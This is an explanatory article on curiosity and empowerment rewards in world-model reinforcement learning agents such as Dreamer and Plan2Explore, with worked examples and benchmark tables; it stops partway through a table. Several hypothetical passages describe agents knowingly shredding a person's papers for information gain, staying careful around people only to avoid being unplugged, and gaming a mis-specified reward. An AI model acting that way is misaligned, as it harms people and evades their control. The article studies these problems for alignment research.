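# Curiosity and empowerment objectives in world-model agents and their indifference to human preferences

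## World-model agents, intrinsic rewards and value learning

Curiosity and empowerment objectives are reward functions that don't refer to any task. A curiosity objective rewards an artificial agent for learning something new about its surroundings, and an empowerment objective rewards it for being able to bring about many different outcomes. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward, use both to make an agent explore before anyone has given it a task. They often combine them with a world model, a learned model that predicts what will happen next given the present state and an action.

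None of these objectives contains a term for what people want. How much this matters depends on what the objectives reward and how the agents pursuing them work.

### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent receives observations from an environment and responds with actions. Its policy is the rule that turns what it has observed so far into the next action. In the textbook account that Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives, a reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, and the agent's goal is the policy with the highest expected sum of these numbers. Most algorithms weight the sum, so that later rewards count for less:

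return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (or discount rate) lies between 0 and 1. Murphy's example uses γ = 0.99 and a single reward of 1 at the end of a route. An agent that arrives in 15 steps collects a discounted reward of 0.86, and one that takes 17 steps collects 0.84, so the shorter route is slightly better. With γ = 0, the agent considers only the immediate reward. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. An agent with γ = 0.997 would then expect the interaction to last roughly 333 steps.

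### World models, latent states and imagined rollouts

A world-model agent first learns to predict its environment, then learns its policy largely from those predictions, whereas many other agents learn a policy directly from trial and error. The best-known examples are the Dreamer algorithms. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the third generation, DreamerV3, which has the following parts.

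An encoder compresses each observation, such as a camera image, into a small set of codes, z. A recurrent network keeps a running memory, h, of earlier codes and actions. Together, h and z form the latent state, a summary of past observations that the world model uses to make predictions. A dynamics predictor estimates z from h alone, and training pulls this estimate and the encoder's output towards each other. If this were the only training objective, the codes could become easy to predict by containing no information. A decoder helps prevent this because it has to rebuild the image from the latent state. Two small networks predict the reward and whether the episode (one run from start to finish) will continue.

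Once the dynamics predictor works, the agent can practise without acting in the real environment. It starts from a latent state drawn from stored experience. A network called the actor picks an action, the memory updates, and the dynamics predictor supplies the next code. This repeats for 16 steps, and the resulting sequence of predicted states is called an imagined rollout. A second network, the critic, estimates the return from each state, including rewards beyond the sixteenth step, and the actor shifts towards actions that do better than the critic's estimate. DreamerV3 uses a discount factor of γ = 0.997 when estimating returns. Rollouts take little compute because no step requires drawing an image. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), the DreamerV2 paper, reports running 2,500 of them in parallel on one graphics processor.

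These agents largely separate prediction from the choice of actions. In the second generation, the world model stays fixed while the actor and critic learn, so the actor's objective does not feed back into how the model represents the world. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced the fourth generation, which enforces a similar separation in a different way. The network that computes actions and rewards has access to the world model's internal representations, but information about the current task cannot flow back into the world model, so the task affects the model's predictions only through the actions.

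### Extrinsic and intrinsic reward

An extrinsic reward is set from outside the agent to specify a task, such as a point for each diamond in a video game. An intrinsic reward is one that the agent computes from its own model, observations or actions, with no task specified. The simplest kind that Murphy lists is based on the number of times, N, that the agent has visited a state, and equals 1/√N. The reward is 1 for the first visit and 0.1 for the hundredth, so the agent tends to move towards states it has seldom visited.

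Designers write the formulas for both extrinsic and intrinsic rewards, but only the extrinsic reward is meant to pick out states of the world that somebody wants. An intrinsic reward based on visit counts picks out whatever is unfamiliar to the agent at that moment, so the same room stops yielding reward once the agent has been there often enough.

One of the two main reasons designers use intrinsic rewards is that extrinsic rewards are often sparse. They are zero almost everywhere, so the agent has nothing to learn from until it succeeds by chance. The usual example is finding diamonds in the game *Minecraft*. A player must obtain a chain of 12 items, each of which depends on earlier ones, in a randomly generated world, and experienced humans need about 20 minutes. Curiosity is not indispensable in such cases, though. DreamerV3 found diamonds in every training run without a curiosity reward,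 using only rewards for reaching milestones and a small bonus for keeping its actions varied. However, it had 100 million steps to learn, or about 100 days of game time.

The other reason, which matters more for what follows, is that often nobody yet knows what the task will be. A household robot might eventually have to open drawers, fold towels or do something its makers never considered, and collecting new data for every job is expensive. An intrinsic reward gives the robot something to do in the meantime that ought to be useful for most jobs. Murphy sorts these rewards into knowledge-based ones, such as curiosity, which are given for learning about the environment, and competence-based ones, such as empowerment, which are given for achieving new goals or mastering skills.

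### Exploring first and receiving a task later

*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a two-phase scheme that makes use of the time before an agent is given a task. The agent, Plan2Explore, gets its intrinsic reward from disagreement among several predictive models.

In the first phase, the agent repeatedly trains its world model on all the data so far, trains an exploration policy in imagined rollouts to maximise the intrinsic reward, and runs that policy in the real environment to collect more data. This produces a dataset and a world model, neither tied to a task. In the second phase, somebody supplies a reward function. The agent learns to predict this reward from its latent states and trains a new actor and critic in imagined rollouts, starting from the world model it already has. Researchers call the result zero-shot if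 the agent does this without further interaction with the environment, and few-shot if it first collects a few episodes of practice at the task. One exploration phase can serve several tasks, so the same simulated body learns to stand, walk, run or flip depending on the reward.

How well this works depends a good deal on the environment. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) compared the world models learned under 24 intrinsic objectives in a common DreamerV3 framework. They used separate actor–critic pairs for exploration and the task, and kept the task reward from influencing the exploration policy or the world model. On 25 simulated movement tasks, after a million steps of exploration with joint positions as input, many of the objectives matched an agent that had trained on the task reward from the start. In Craftax, a game of gathering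 and crafting that the agent sees as images, the best objective reached 51% of the task-trained agent's score after five million steps. Curiosity objectives did best overall, and in Craftax a plain prediction-error reward beat more elaborate ones. The gap between the two environments is unsurprising, because walking and running use the same body and physics, whereas making a stone pickaxe requires a particular sequence of steps that an agent exploring without the task reward has little incentive to complete.

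In a smaller study, *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) trained Dreamer agents in grid worlds on intrinsic rewards only, then tested them in new layouts on extrinsic rewards only.

An agent can also learn a world model before it has a task by using recorded data instead of exploring. The fourth-generation Dreamer learned *Minecraft* from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without acting in the game while learning, and then obtained diamonds in 0.7% of hour-long test episodes. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap chose this setting partly because running a partially trained agent on a physical robot is often unsafe. The recordings also show people doing what they wanted to do in the game. An agent that gathers its own data lacks this guidance, and only the intrinsic reward directs its behaviour throughout the first phase.

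### Entropy and mutual information

Both families of objective rest on two quantities from information theory. The entropy of an uncertain outcome X measures how unpredictable it is, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes x, each with probability p(x). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because one can usually guess the result. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0.

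Mutual information measures how much the knowledge of one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y | X) is the entropy of Y that remains, on average, once X is known. Suppose a box holds two trick coins, one with two heads and one with two tails. Somebody draws one at random and flips it. Let X be the coin and Y the result. Before the flip, heads and tails are equally likely, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Anyone who knew which coin it was would know the result, so H(Y | X) is 0 and the mutual information is 1 bit. Mutual information is symmetric, so an observer who sees the result also learns which coin was drawn.

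If the trick coins are replaced with two biased ones, the first landing heads 90% of the time and the second 10%, the flip still has 1 bit of uncertainty. But knowing which coin was flipped now leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the result, so the mutual information falls to about 0.53 bits. If both coins are fair, it falls to zero.

The flip has the same entropy in all three versions, but an observer learns a different amount from it in each. With the two-headed and two-tailed coins, the uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that more data would remove it, and here a single flip is enough. With the fair coins, the uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from randomness in the environment and more flips cannot reduce it. An objective that rewards unpredictable outcomes treats the three boxes alike, while one that rewards mutual information between the outcome and the coin does not.

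The two variables in the formula therefore determine what an objective rewards. Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020), in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, organise a large part of the field this way. Mutual information between future observations and the unknown parameters of the agent's model gives information gain, a form of curiosity, while mutual information between future observations and the agent's own actions gives empowerment. They suggest that agents with powerful world models could explore in this way and become highly adaptive, "rendering task rewards optional". The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. The suggestion concerns how capable such agents could become and does not address how they would treat the people around them.

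### Understanding what people want and caring about it

A world model can include people. An agent that has watched an office for long enough may predict very accurately that the staff will be upset if a machine shreds their files. In that limited sense, the agent has a model of what people want. It "cares" about what they want, in an equally limited sense that implies nothing about feelings, if the prediction counts in its reward, so that policies score lower because they upset people.

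A Dreamer-style agent can predict that an action will upset people without giving that prediction any weight. Its world model predicts the consequences of each action, and its actor ranks the actions by reward. If the reward is based only on visit counts, a prediction that office staff will be upset doesn't directly affect the ranking. It can still matter indirectly, for instance if upset staff tend to unplug machines, since an unplugged machine visits no new states. An agent could be careful around people for that reason, but only for as long as they might unplug it.

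Extrinsic rewards do not remove the problem by themselves. Murphy describes a football-playing agent whose designers reward it for touching the ball, so it may learn to touch the ball repeatedly instead of trying to win. Because the fault is in the reward, a more accurate model of football would only help the agent collect it.

Value learning is any process by which an agent acquires an objective from evidence about what people want. The agent first has to estimate people's preferences, which is a prediction problem that a world model helps with. It then has to make that estimate its objective, and a world model does not help with this step. The two-phase scheme is somewhat encouraging about the second step, because Sekar and colleagues were able to replace the novelty reward with a task reward and keep the same world model. In principle, a reward that refers to human preferences could also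 replace the novelty reward.

In practice, an agent's world model and its objective are not fully separate. In DreamerV3, the task reward helps shape the latent state, although Hafner and colleagues found, by switching off one learning signal at a time, that performance depended mostly on reconstructing observations. Even when designers block this direct influence, the objective still shapes the world model through the experience the agent collects, as Keller and colleagues note of the intrinsic objectives in their own agents. An agent that explores out of curiosity will learn about human preferences to the extent that they are a good source of novelty, and its model of them may be poor because something else in its environment was more informative.

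### The three doors

A small invented example lets us compare the objectives with exact numbers. An agent in a hall with three doors must pick one and cannot come back.

- **Left:** a screen shows one of 8 images at random, each with the same probability. The agent already knows these odds.
- **Middle:** a machine obeys one of 4 rules, and as far as the agent knows all 4 are equally likely. Entering reveals the rule. It also shreds a person's papers, and the agent knows in advance that it will.
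- **Right:** a workshop leads to 4 rooms, all of which the agent already knows. It must walk on to one of them, whichever it chooses, and stay there.

The papers survive if the agent goes left or right. The agent has no task in the building and receives no extrinsic reward for going through any of the doors.

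## Information gain as an objective

Information gain is the expected reduction, in bits, of an agent's uncertainty about how its environment works. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed the measure in 1956 to quantify how much a person learns from running an experiment. A curious agent treats every action as an experiment and picks the actions with the highest information gain.

### Two ways to calculate it

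Let θ stand for what the agent doesn't know about its environment, such as which rule the machine behind the middle door follows, and let o be the observation the agent will make after a given action. The agent assigns a probability p(θ) to each possibility. When it observes o, it uses Bayes' rule to update these beliefs to p(θ | o).

One can express the expected information gain as the mutual information between θ and o:

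I(θ; o) = H(θ) − H(θ | o)

This is the uncertainty that the agent has now, minus the uncertainty it expects to have left afterwards. Alternatively, one can measure how far the observation will move the agent's beliefs. This takes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions q and p are identical and positive when they differ:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) log₂ (q(x) / p(x))

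For each possible observation, take the divergence of the new beliefs from the old ones. Then average over the observations, weighting each by its probability:

Σ p(o) KL(p(θ | o) ‖ p(θ))

The two expressions are equal. The logarithm inside the divergence splits into log₂ p(θ | o) minus log₂ p(θ). The average of log₂ p(θ | o) is −H(θ | o). The average of −log₂ p(θ) is H(θ), because the new beliefs, averaged over the agent's possible observations, equal the old ones. (If they didn't, the agent could predict how the evidence would change its beliefs, and should have changed them already.) The sum is H(θ) − H(θ | o), the mutual information.

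For a single observation, however, the two measures can differ a lot. Take the biased coins again, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%, and suppose an observer is already 90% sure of holding the coin that favours heads. The next flip has these possible effects:

| Result | Probability | Fall in entropy | KL divergence of new beliefs from old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.82 | 0.37 bits | 0.10 bits |
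| Tails | 0.18 | −0.53 bits | 0.74 bits |
| Average | | 0.21 bits | 0.21 bits |

Tails leaves the observer undecided between the coins, so the entropy rises even though the observer's beliefs have changed a lot. An agent that maximises expected reward will choose the same actions under either measure, because the two measures have the same average.

Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, works through the algebra line by line and arrives at a third form:

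Σ p(θ) KL(p(o | θ) ‖ p(o))

Expected information gain can be calculated by comparing what each hypothesis predicts with what the agent predicts from all of them together. If all the hypotheses predict the same result for an action, the agent gains no information by taking it, even if it is very unsure which hypothesis is true.

### Surprise is information plus noise

Many curiosity rewards measure surprise instead. The surprise of an observation is −log₂ p(o), so an observation that the agent thought had one chance in eight yields 3 bits. Its expected value is H(o), the entropy of the next observation. Because mutual information is symmetric, one can split this into two parts:

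H(o) = I(θ; o) + H(o | θ)

Expected surprise is information gain plus noise, the unpredictability that would remain even if the agent knew exactly how its environment worked. Prediction error is easier to compute in a neural network, but it has the same weakness of mixing epistemic uncertainty with aleatoric uncertainty.

The screen's 8 images give the next observation an entropy of log₂ 8 = 3 bits, but this is all noise because the agent already knows the odds. The machine's 4 rules give an entropy of log₂ 4 = 2 bits, all of which is information about which rule the machine follows. In the workshop the entropy is 0 bits, because the agent knows which room it will choose.

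| Door | Entropy of next observation | Noise | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (screen) | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Middle (machine) | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Right (workshop) | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The surprise-seeker goes left and watches the screen. The information-seeker goes to the middle and starts the machine, which shreds the papers. The agent knew this would happen, so the shredding does not affect either score. The surprise-seeker leaves the papers alone only because the screen has so many images. With two images, the screen would offer 1 bit, and both agents would start the machine.

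### The noisy-television problem

Suppose the agent can return to the machine and the screen repeatedly. The machine yields 2 bits the first time and nothing after that, because the agent then knows the rule. The screen yields 3 bits of surprise every time. Even if the machine had 1,024 possible rules and yielded 10 bits, four looks at the screen would yield more, at 12 bits. Over a long enough period, a surprise-seeking agent does best by staying in front of the screen and leaving the rest of the building unexplored. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, after a television that shows random static or random channels.

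Jürgen Schmidhuber used prediction error as a curiosity reward in 1991, but this can keep rewarding an agent for watching unpredictable noise. In another design from the same year, he rewarded improvement in the predictions, which pure noise cannot supply for long. Pathak and colleagues (2017) kept prediction error but measured it only on image features that help identify the agent's last action. A flickering light outside the agent's control then yields little reward. This doesn't help if the agent can change the channel on a television, because its actions then have visible and unpredictable effects.

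Information gain avoids the problem in principle because it leaves out the noise term. In one of Aslanides's demonstrations, agents that sought entropy got stuck on a source of noise and stopped exploring, while an agent that sought information gain explored normally. The Craftax results of Keller and colleagues suggest that surprise can still be a good practical choice in environments without such a source of noise.

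### Knowledge-seeking agents

The most thorough theory of such agents concerns idealised ones. It began in 2011, when Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* defined an agent whose only goal is to explore its world completely, without a teacher or external reward. The agent assigns a probability to every environment in some countable class. In the most ambitious version, the class includes every environment a computer program could simulate, and shorter programs start with more weight. The agent updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and chooses actions by considering all possible futures up to some horizon.

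Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) observe in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that knowledge-seeking agents differ from Bayesian reward-maximisers, such as the standard idealised agent AIXI, only in their utility function. No computer could run any of these agents exactly. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that a program could approach a near-optimal knowledge-seeking policy. Its answers would eventually settle, but nobody running it could generally tell when they had.

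The entropy-seeking version has two forms. The Shannon knowledge-seeking agent (Shannon-KSA) receives a reward of −log₂ p(o) for each observation o, which is the observation's surprise. Square-KSA receives −p(o), so it also gets more reward for observations it thought unlikely. Its expected reward is −1/8 at the left door, −1/4 at the middle door and −1 at the right door, so it chooses the screen, as Shannon-KSA does.

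*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) introduced the information-seeking version, KL-KSA. This agent's utility is the reduction in the entropy of its beliefs, and it starts the machine.

In deterministic environments the noise term is zero, so seeking entropy and seeking information are equivalent. Leike and Hutter report that both kinds of agent are strongly asymptotically optimal in computable deterministic environments, meaning that the value of the agent's policy converges almost surely to the highest possible value. This value is the agent's own measure of entropy or information, so the theorem guarantees thorough exploration but not good performance by any other standard.

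In environments with randomness, only the information-seeking agent, KL-KSA, keeps its guarantees. Orseau and colleagues showed that it does not count noise as information and avoids inescapable traps. It also learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. AIXI lacks this last property. It learns how well its own policy does, but it may stop exploring while still wrong about the alternatives. A knowledge-seeker can put all its effort into exploring because it has no other reward to pursue.

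Entropy-seeking can also go wrong when the agent leaves the possibility of an ending out of its entropy sum. Leike and Hutter describe a case with two possible environments, either of which may end at the next step. One action reveals which environment the agent is in but ends the interaction 90% of the time. The other reveals nothing and ends it half the time. With the ending left out, the revealing action scores 0.43 bits and the useless one 0.5 bits, so the agent picks the useless one. Rescaling the probabilities of the remaining observations so that they add up to 1 changes the scores to 1 bit and 0 bits.

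### How long the drive lasts

Surprise can go on forever, but information about a fixed environment runs out. The gain at each step is the entropy of the agent's beliefs before the step minus the entropy after it. When one adds up the steps, everything in between cancels:

total gain = H(beliefs at the start) − H(beliefs at the end)

Entropy cannot be negative, so the total information gain cannot exceed the entropy of the agent's prior (its initial beliefs). An agent that starts with four equally likely rules can gain at most 2 bits, however long it operates. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, notes that a finite-entropy prior is therefore enough to keep the information-seeker's value finite over an infinite future. An entropy-seeker has no such limit, so its future rewards must be discounted to keep its value finite.

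The bound also limits how often the agent can expect to learn more than a given amount. If its prior has an entropy of 1,000 bits, there can be at most 100,000 steps, on average, at which it expects to gain at least 0.01 bits. As the gains shrink, even a small extrinsic reward will outweigh them. BayesExp, an agent Tor Lattimore designed in 2013, uses this limit. It seeks information whenever the most it could expect to learn exceeds a threshold, and pursues reward otherwise. The threshold falls slowly towards zero, and so does the share of time the agent spends exploring.

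A curious agent's incentive to experiment on a fixed environment must fade, which is somewhat reassuring, but there are several reasons not to rely heavily on this.

The total information gain can be large, and the last part of it can be slow to collect. Aslanides tested an information-seeking agent in a 10-by-10 grid containing a dispenser that gave rewards at random. At step 200, the agent had long since visited every reachable tile but was still exploring, because a visit without a reward does not prove that a tile has no dispenser.

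The entropy of the prior can also be infinite. This is true of the universal prior over all computable environments, because its weights fall off too slowly. It is also true of beliefs about a continuous quantity, if the agent wants to know it to unlimited precision. An agent estimating the bias of a coin never finishes, though it learns less from each flip. After 1,000 flips, the next one provides roughly 0.0007 bits. Similarly, an information-seeking agent that didn't know the odds of the screen's images would watch it for a while before losing interest.

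The drive can also stop while the agent is still uncertain. Aslanides's example is the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. No experiment before Tuesday can rule this out, so the agent can't gain information by testing it until then.

Finally, the limit comes too late for the papers behind the middle door. The agent uses up the machine's 2 bits by starting it.

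### From the ideal to neural networks

A neural network can have millions of weights, so nobody can compute exact Bayesian beliefs about all of them. Two methods from the 2010s replaced these beliefs with something easier to compute, each starting from a different form of information gain.

VIME (Houthooft et al., 2016) rewarded an agent according to how much each observation changed its beliefs. Its predictive network stored a mean and a spread for each weight instead of a single number. After an observation, the network updated these values, and the agent received the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old as a bonus on top of any extrinsic reward. Because the agent could calculate this bonus only after acting, it had to find informative observations by trial and error.

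MAX (Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez, 2019) used several separately trained networks as a sample of the hypotheses that the data still allowed. It compared the entropy of their averaged prediction with the average entropy of their individual predictions. If two networks both give heads and tails equal probability, the difference is 0 bits. If one is certain of heads and the other of tails, it is 1 bit. This difference is H(o) − H(o | θ), with the networks in place of θ. Computing it requires only predictions, so the agent could identify informative actions in advance and plan how to reach them. Plan2Explore later used a simpler measure, the variance across the networks' predictions.

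### Counting the same information once

Scoring every step of a plan separately creates another problem. Suppose the machine behind the middle door had two buttons, either of which reveals its rule. Each button on its own is worth 2 bits, and so are both together, as the chain rule for mutual information makes explicit:

I(θ; o₁, o₂) = I(θ; o₁) + I(θ; o₂ | o₁) = 2 + 0

A Dreamer-style agent doesn't retrain its models during an imagined rollout, so if it scores each step separately, it credits the plan with 4 bits. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026) point out in *CIG* that such an agent can spend an entire imagined rollout returning to one uncertain corridor junction while ignoring other places it knows equally little about.

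Their method, Conditional Information Gain (CIG), discounts what earlier steps in the same rollout would already have revealed. It uses five networks, and at each imagined step it records how each network's prediction deviates from the average of the five. The reward at a step is then

r = log (disagreement + noise floor − disagreement already explained)

The noise floor is an estimate of the networks' ordinary prediction error, and it makes small disagreements count for little. The subtracted part depends on how closely the pattern of deviations resembles the patterns at earlier steps. Suppose the disagreement is 1 at each of two steps and the noise floor is 0.1. The quantity in brackets is 1.1 at the first step. At the second step, it is still 1.1 if the networks disagree in an unrelated way, but it drops to 0.19 if they disagree in exactly the same way.

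An exact calculation would be of little use with so few networks, because finding out which of five is right provides at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, of information, and a single observation can provide all of it. Joseph and colleagues avoid this limit by reducing the comparison between each pair of steps to one number. The total is then no longer a formal bound on information gain, so CIG is a score with some of the same properties rather than a measurement in bits.

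Joseph and colleagues compared CIG with six other curiosity rewards on twelve tasks. All the agents were built on DreamerV2 and received no extrinsic reward. In the grid-world tasks, the researchers counted how often an agent solved a puzzle without being given it as a goal. In a chain of seven rooms, CIG solved about ten times as many puzzles as Plan2Explore, which differed only in its reward. CIG also had the highest overall score, and its estimated chance of beating any given rival on a randomly chosen task was above 79%.

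Five of the tasks included a noisy television with a remote control. In the grid worlds, one otherwise useless action changed the colours of the floor or of an orb at random. Success rates there fell almost to zero for every method except CIG and Plan2Explore. Joseph and colleagues describe these two as immune by construction, since networks that have learned the average of a random process agree about it. But when a four-legged robot could change the colours of a maze's walls, Plan2Explore explored less of the maze than it did without this noise, while CIG's exploration fell only slightly. One likely reason is that networks need a lot of data before they agree on what to expect from noise.

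Other methods beat CIG on some tasks. In a maze with locked and blocked doors and no television, a method that rewards variety in the states an agent visits solved about twice as many puzzles as CIG. Plan2Explore was faster than CIG on an easy tabletop task. Each method had five runs per task, so the smaller differences are uncertain. CIG's clearest gains came where successive steps tend to reveal the same information, as when a robot is still learning to walk, because double counting should do the most harm there.

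## How Plan2Explore turns model disagreement into curiosity

Plan2Explore rewards an agent for reaching situations for which five small neural networks make different predictions. The variance among the predictions is a proxy for information gain, and the agent can calculate it even for situations it has only imagined. Several later world-model agents use the same reward, and others use it as a baseline.

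### The exploration loop

The agent begins with a few episodes of random actions, then repeatedly trains its world model, trains an exploration policy in imagined rollouts and collects more data. In each cycle, it also trains the five predictors on the same data as the world model. Each predictor takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next image embedding, the list of 1,024 numbers that the encoder produces from a camera image. The exploration policy's reward at each imagined step is the variance among the five predictions.

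The five predictors have the same structure, but they start from different random weights and see the data in a different order. Training pulls them towards the same prediction where the agent has plenty of data. Their predictions differ where it has none, because they still depend on the random starting weights.

The reward for visiting a place therefore falls as the agent learns about it, so the exploration policy has to keep changing. The predictors add little computation to training because they are small and predict only one step ahead. Sekar and colleagues also tried training them to predict parts of the latent state, but predicting the image embedding worked better.

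### Disagreement at the three doors

Suppose there are K predictors, and they predict the values μ₁ to μ_K for some quantity. If μ̄ is the average of these values, the disagreement is

D = (1 / (K − 1)) Σ (μₖ − μ̄)²

An embedding contains many numbers, so the agent combines their variances and multiplies the result by 10,000, a factor that improved performance in some environments.

To apply this to the doors, suppose the agent has four predictors and a single number describes what it will observe. The machine's rules are numbered 0 to 3, the screen's images 1 to 8, and the workshop's rooms 1 to 4. The agent has no data from the machine, and each predictor happens to favour a different rule. The four predictions average 1.5, so the disagreement is (2.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 2.25) / 3 = 5/3.

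| Door | Four predictions | Disagreement | Disagreement after one visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (screen) | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle (machine) | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 5/3 | 0 |
| Right (workshop) | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0 |

The agent already knows the screen well, so every predictor has learned the average image number, 4.5. No image has that number, so the prediction is always wrong, but the reward is 0 because the predictors agree. The agent goes to the middle and starts the machine, as the ideal information-seeker did. Adding a second number for the condition of the papers would change nothing, because all four predictors would predict shredded papers. The last column assumes that the predictors learn the rule perfectly from one visit, though a real network might need more.

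An unfamiliar screen would hold the agent's attention for a while. If each predictor had learned from its own random sample of images, their average disagreement would be about 0.5 with 10 images each and about 0.05 with 100.

### From information gain to variance

Let w be the unknown best weights for a predictor, and let e be the next embedding. The information gain for a given latent state and action is the total uncertainty about e minus the noise:

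I(e; w) = H(e) − H(e | w)

So far this is exact. Sekar and colleagues then make a series of simplifications to get from this expression to the variance.

Plan2Explore replaces the agent's beliefs about all possible weights with five trained networks, each treated as equally likely to be right. Five networks are a small sample of the hypotheses that fit the data. If all five make the same wrong prediction about an unvisited place, the disagreement there is zero and the agent has no incentive to check.

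Next, Sekar and colleagues treat each prediction as the centre of a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with a fixed width. The entropy of a bell curve depends only on its width, so H(e | w) is the same for every action and the agent can ignore it. Real noise varies from place to place, and they point out that the method still works then, but measures only what the agent would learn about the average outcome. Suppose all the predictors expect an average image number of 4.5, but the agent doesn't know whether the screen shows images 1 to 8 or only images 4 and 5. The disagreement is zero, even though the agent could still learn which images the screen shows.

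The remaining step is to maximise H(e), the entropy of a mixture of five bell curves, which has no convenient formula. The entropy is highest when the curves are far enough apart not to overlap, so Sekar and colleagues use the variance of the curves' centres instead. This substitution is an approximation even if one accepts the earlier assumptions. When the curves overlap a lot, the variance is a good guide to the information gain. Once they are clearly separate, one observation is enough to tell which network is right, so moving them further apart increases the variance but adds no information.

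If the machine's rules are renumbered 0, 10, 20 and 30, the disagreement rises from 5/3 to 500/3, although learning the rule still provides 2 bits of information. The reward therefore depends on how far apart the possible outcomes are in the encoder's embedding. An agent might prefer to investigate an uncertainty whose outcomes look very different over one whose outcomes look similar, even if both would teach it the same amount.

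CIG, which avoids counting the same information twice, partly corrects this by adding a noise floor and taking a logarithm. Joseph and colleagues tested the parts of CIG's reward separately on a four-legged robot in a maze. Leaving out the discount for repeated information slowed exploration, but the noise floor made no clear difference by itself. The missing noise scale in Plan2Explore's reward may therefore be a minor flaw, at least in environments with little noise.

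### Why a noisy screen stops paying

A year before Plan2Explore, *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) used model disagreement as a curiosity reward. The idea came from active learning, where a person labels the examples on which a committee of classifiers disagrees.

One of their tests used images of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 always led to another 0, and an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. After enough examples, the disagreement reward was close to zero for both, but the prediction-error reward stayed higher for the 1s, as in the noisy-television problem. In a simulated maze with a television and a remote control, agents that also received a reward for finding a target did better with disagreement than with prediction error. Without the television, the two rewards performed similarly.

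Pathak and colleagues also ran their method on a real robot arm, which chose where on a table to push or grasp. After 700 interactions, about 67% of its actions touched an object in tests with objects it had never seen, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for a policy trained on prediction error.

This comparison changed both the reward and the training method. Prediction error depends on what the environment does next, so the researchers had to train the prediction-error policy by trial and error. Disagreement depends only on the networks, so the researchers could calculate directly how to change an action to increase it. In a simulation with one object, this direct calculation was about ten times faster than trial and error with the same disagreement reward. Much of the robot's advantage may therefore have come from the training method.

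### Looking for novelty in advance

An agent can calculate its prediction error only after it has seen what happened. If it learns from that error alone, it tends to return to places that surprised it before, even though they are now less new. Such an agent would have to enter the middle door by chance. It would then come to prefer that door just as it ran out of new things to learn from the machine.

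Plan2Explore calculates disagreement at each step of an imagined rollout, so its actor can learn a route to a place the agent has never visited. A drawback is that the agent relies on its world model where the model has had the least training. It doesn't need accurate predictions of what is there, though, as long as it can detect that its predictors disagree.

### Performance once a task arrives

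Once someone supplies a reward function, the agent uses it to label its stored data with the reward each step would have earned. It trains its reward predictor on these labels and then learns a new task policy without the disagreement reward.

Sekar and colleagues tested this on 20 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard benchmark in which agents balance, swing or move simulated bodies. The agents saw only 64-by-64-pixel images. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, and the highest possible score was about 1,000. They ran each experiment three times with different random seeds.

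In the zero-shot test, the agents explored for 3.5 million steps and then attempted the task without practicing it. Dreamer, which received the task reward throughout, was the benchmark.

| Task | Plan2Explore | Prediction error | Random actions | Dreamer with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper Hop | 432.58 | 389.64 | 12.11 | 336.57 |
| Cheetah Run | 784.45 | 495.55 | 0.78 | 888.84 |
| Pendulum Swingup | 792.71 | 56.80 | 16.96 | 829.21 |
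| Finger Turn Hard | 270.83 | 289.65 | 464.01 | 435.56 |
| Reacher Hard | 66.76 | 123.50 | 4.10 | 438.34 |
| Quadruped Walk | 182.87 | 368.45 | 129.73 | 921.25 |
| Average of all 20 tasks | 563.58 | 489.26 | 342.11 | 694.77 |

On average, Plan2Explore reached 81% of Dreamer's score without receiving rewards while it explored. It outscored Dreamer on two tasks, including one that required a one-legged body to hop. But an agent trained on data from random actions also reached about half of Dreamer's average score, so some of the tasks required little exploration.

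Plan2Explore outscored prediction error on average, but the lead is uncertain. It did better on 12 tasks and worse on 8, and Pendulum Swingup alone accounts for half of the difference in the averages. With only three runs per task, small differences could be due to chance.

The four-legged walker was among Plan2Explore's worst failures, a result Sekar and colleagues do not explain. One possible reason is the double counting that Joseph and colleagues later described, since an agent that cannot yet walk keeps encountering the same gap in its knowledge.

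A task reward can also narrow what an agent learns. When Sekar and colleagues trained Dreamer to make a simulated cheetah run forwards, the resulting world model was little better for running backwards or flipping than one trained on random data. Plan2Explore did well on all of these tasks with a single world model.

The few-shot test used eight of the tasks. The agents explored for 1 million steps and then practiced with the task reward for 150,000 steps (150 episodes). Dreamer had the reward for all 1.15 million steps. The "one-step" column shows a version of Plan2Explore that cannot plan to reach places more than one step away from its stored data. MAX is the earlier method that compares entropies, adapted here to work with images.

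| Task | Plan2Explore | Prediction error | One-step | MAX | Random actions | Dreamer with rewards |
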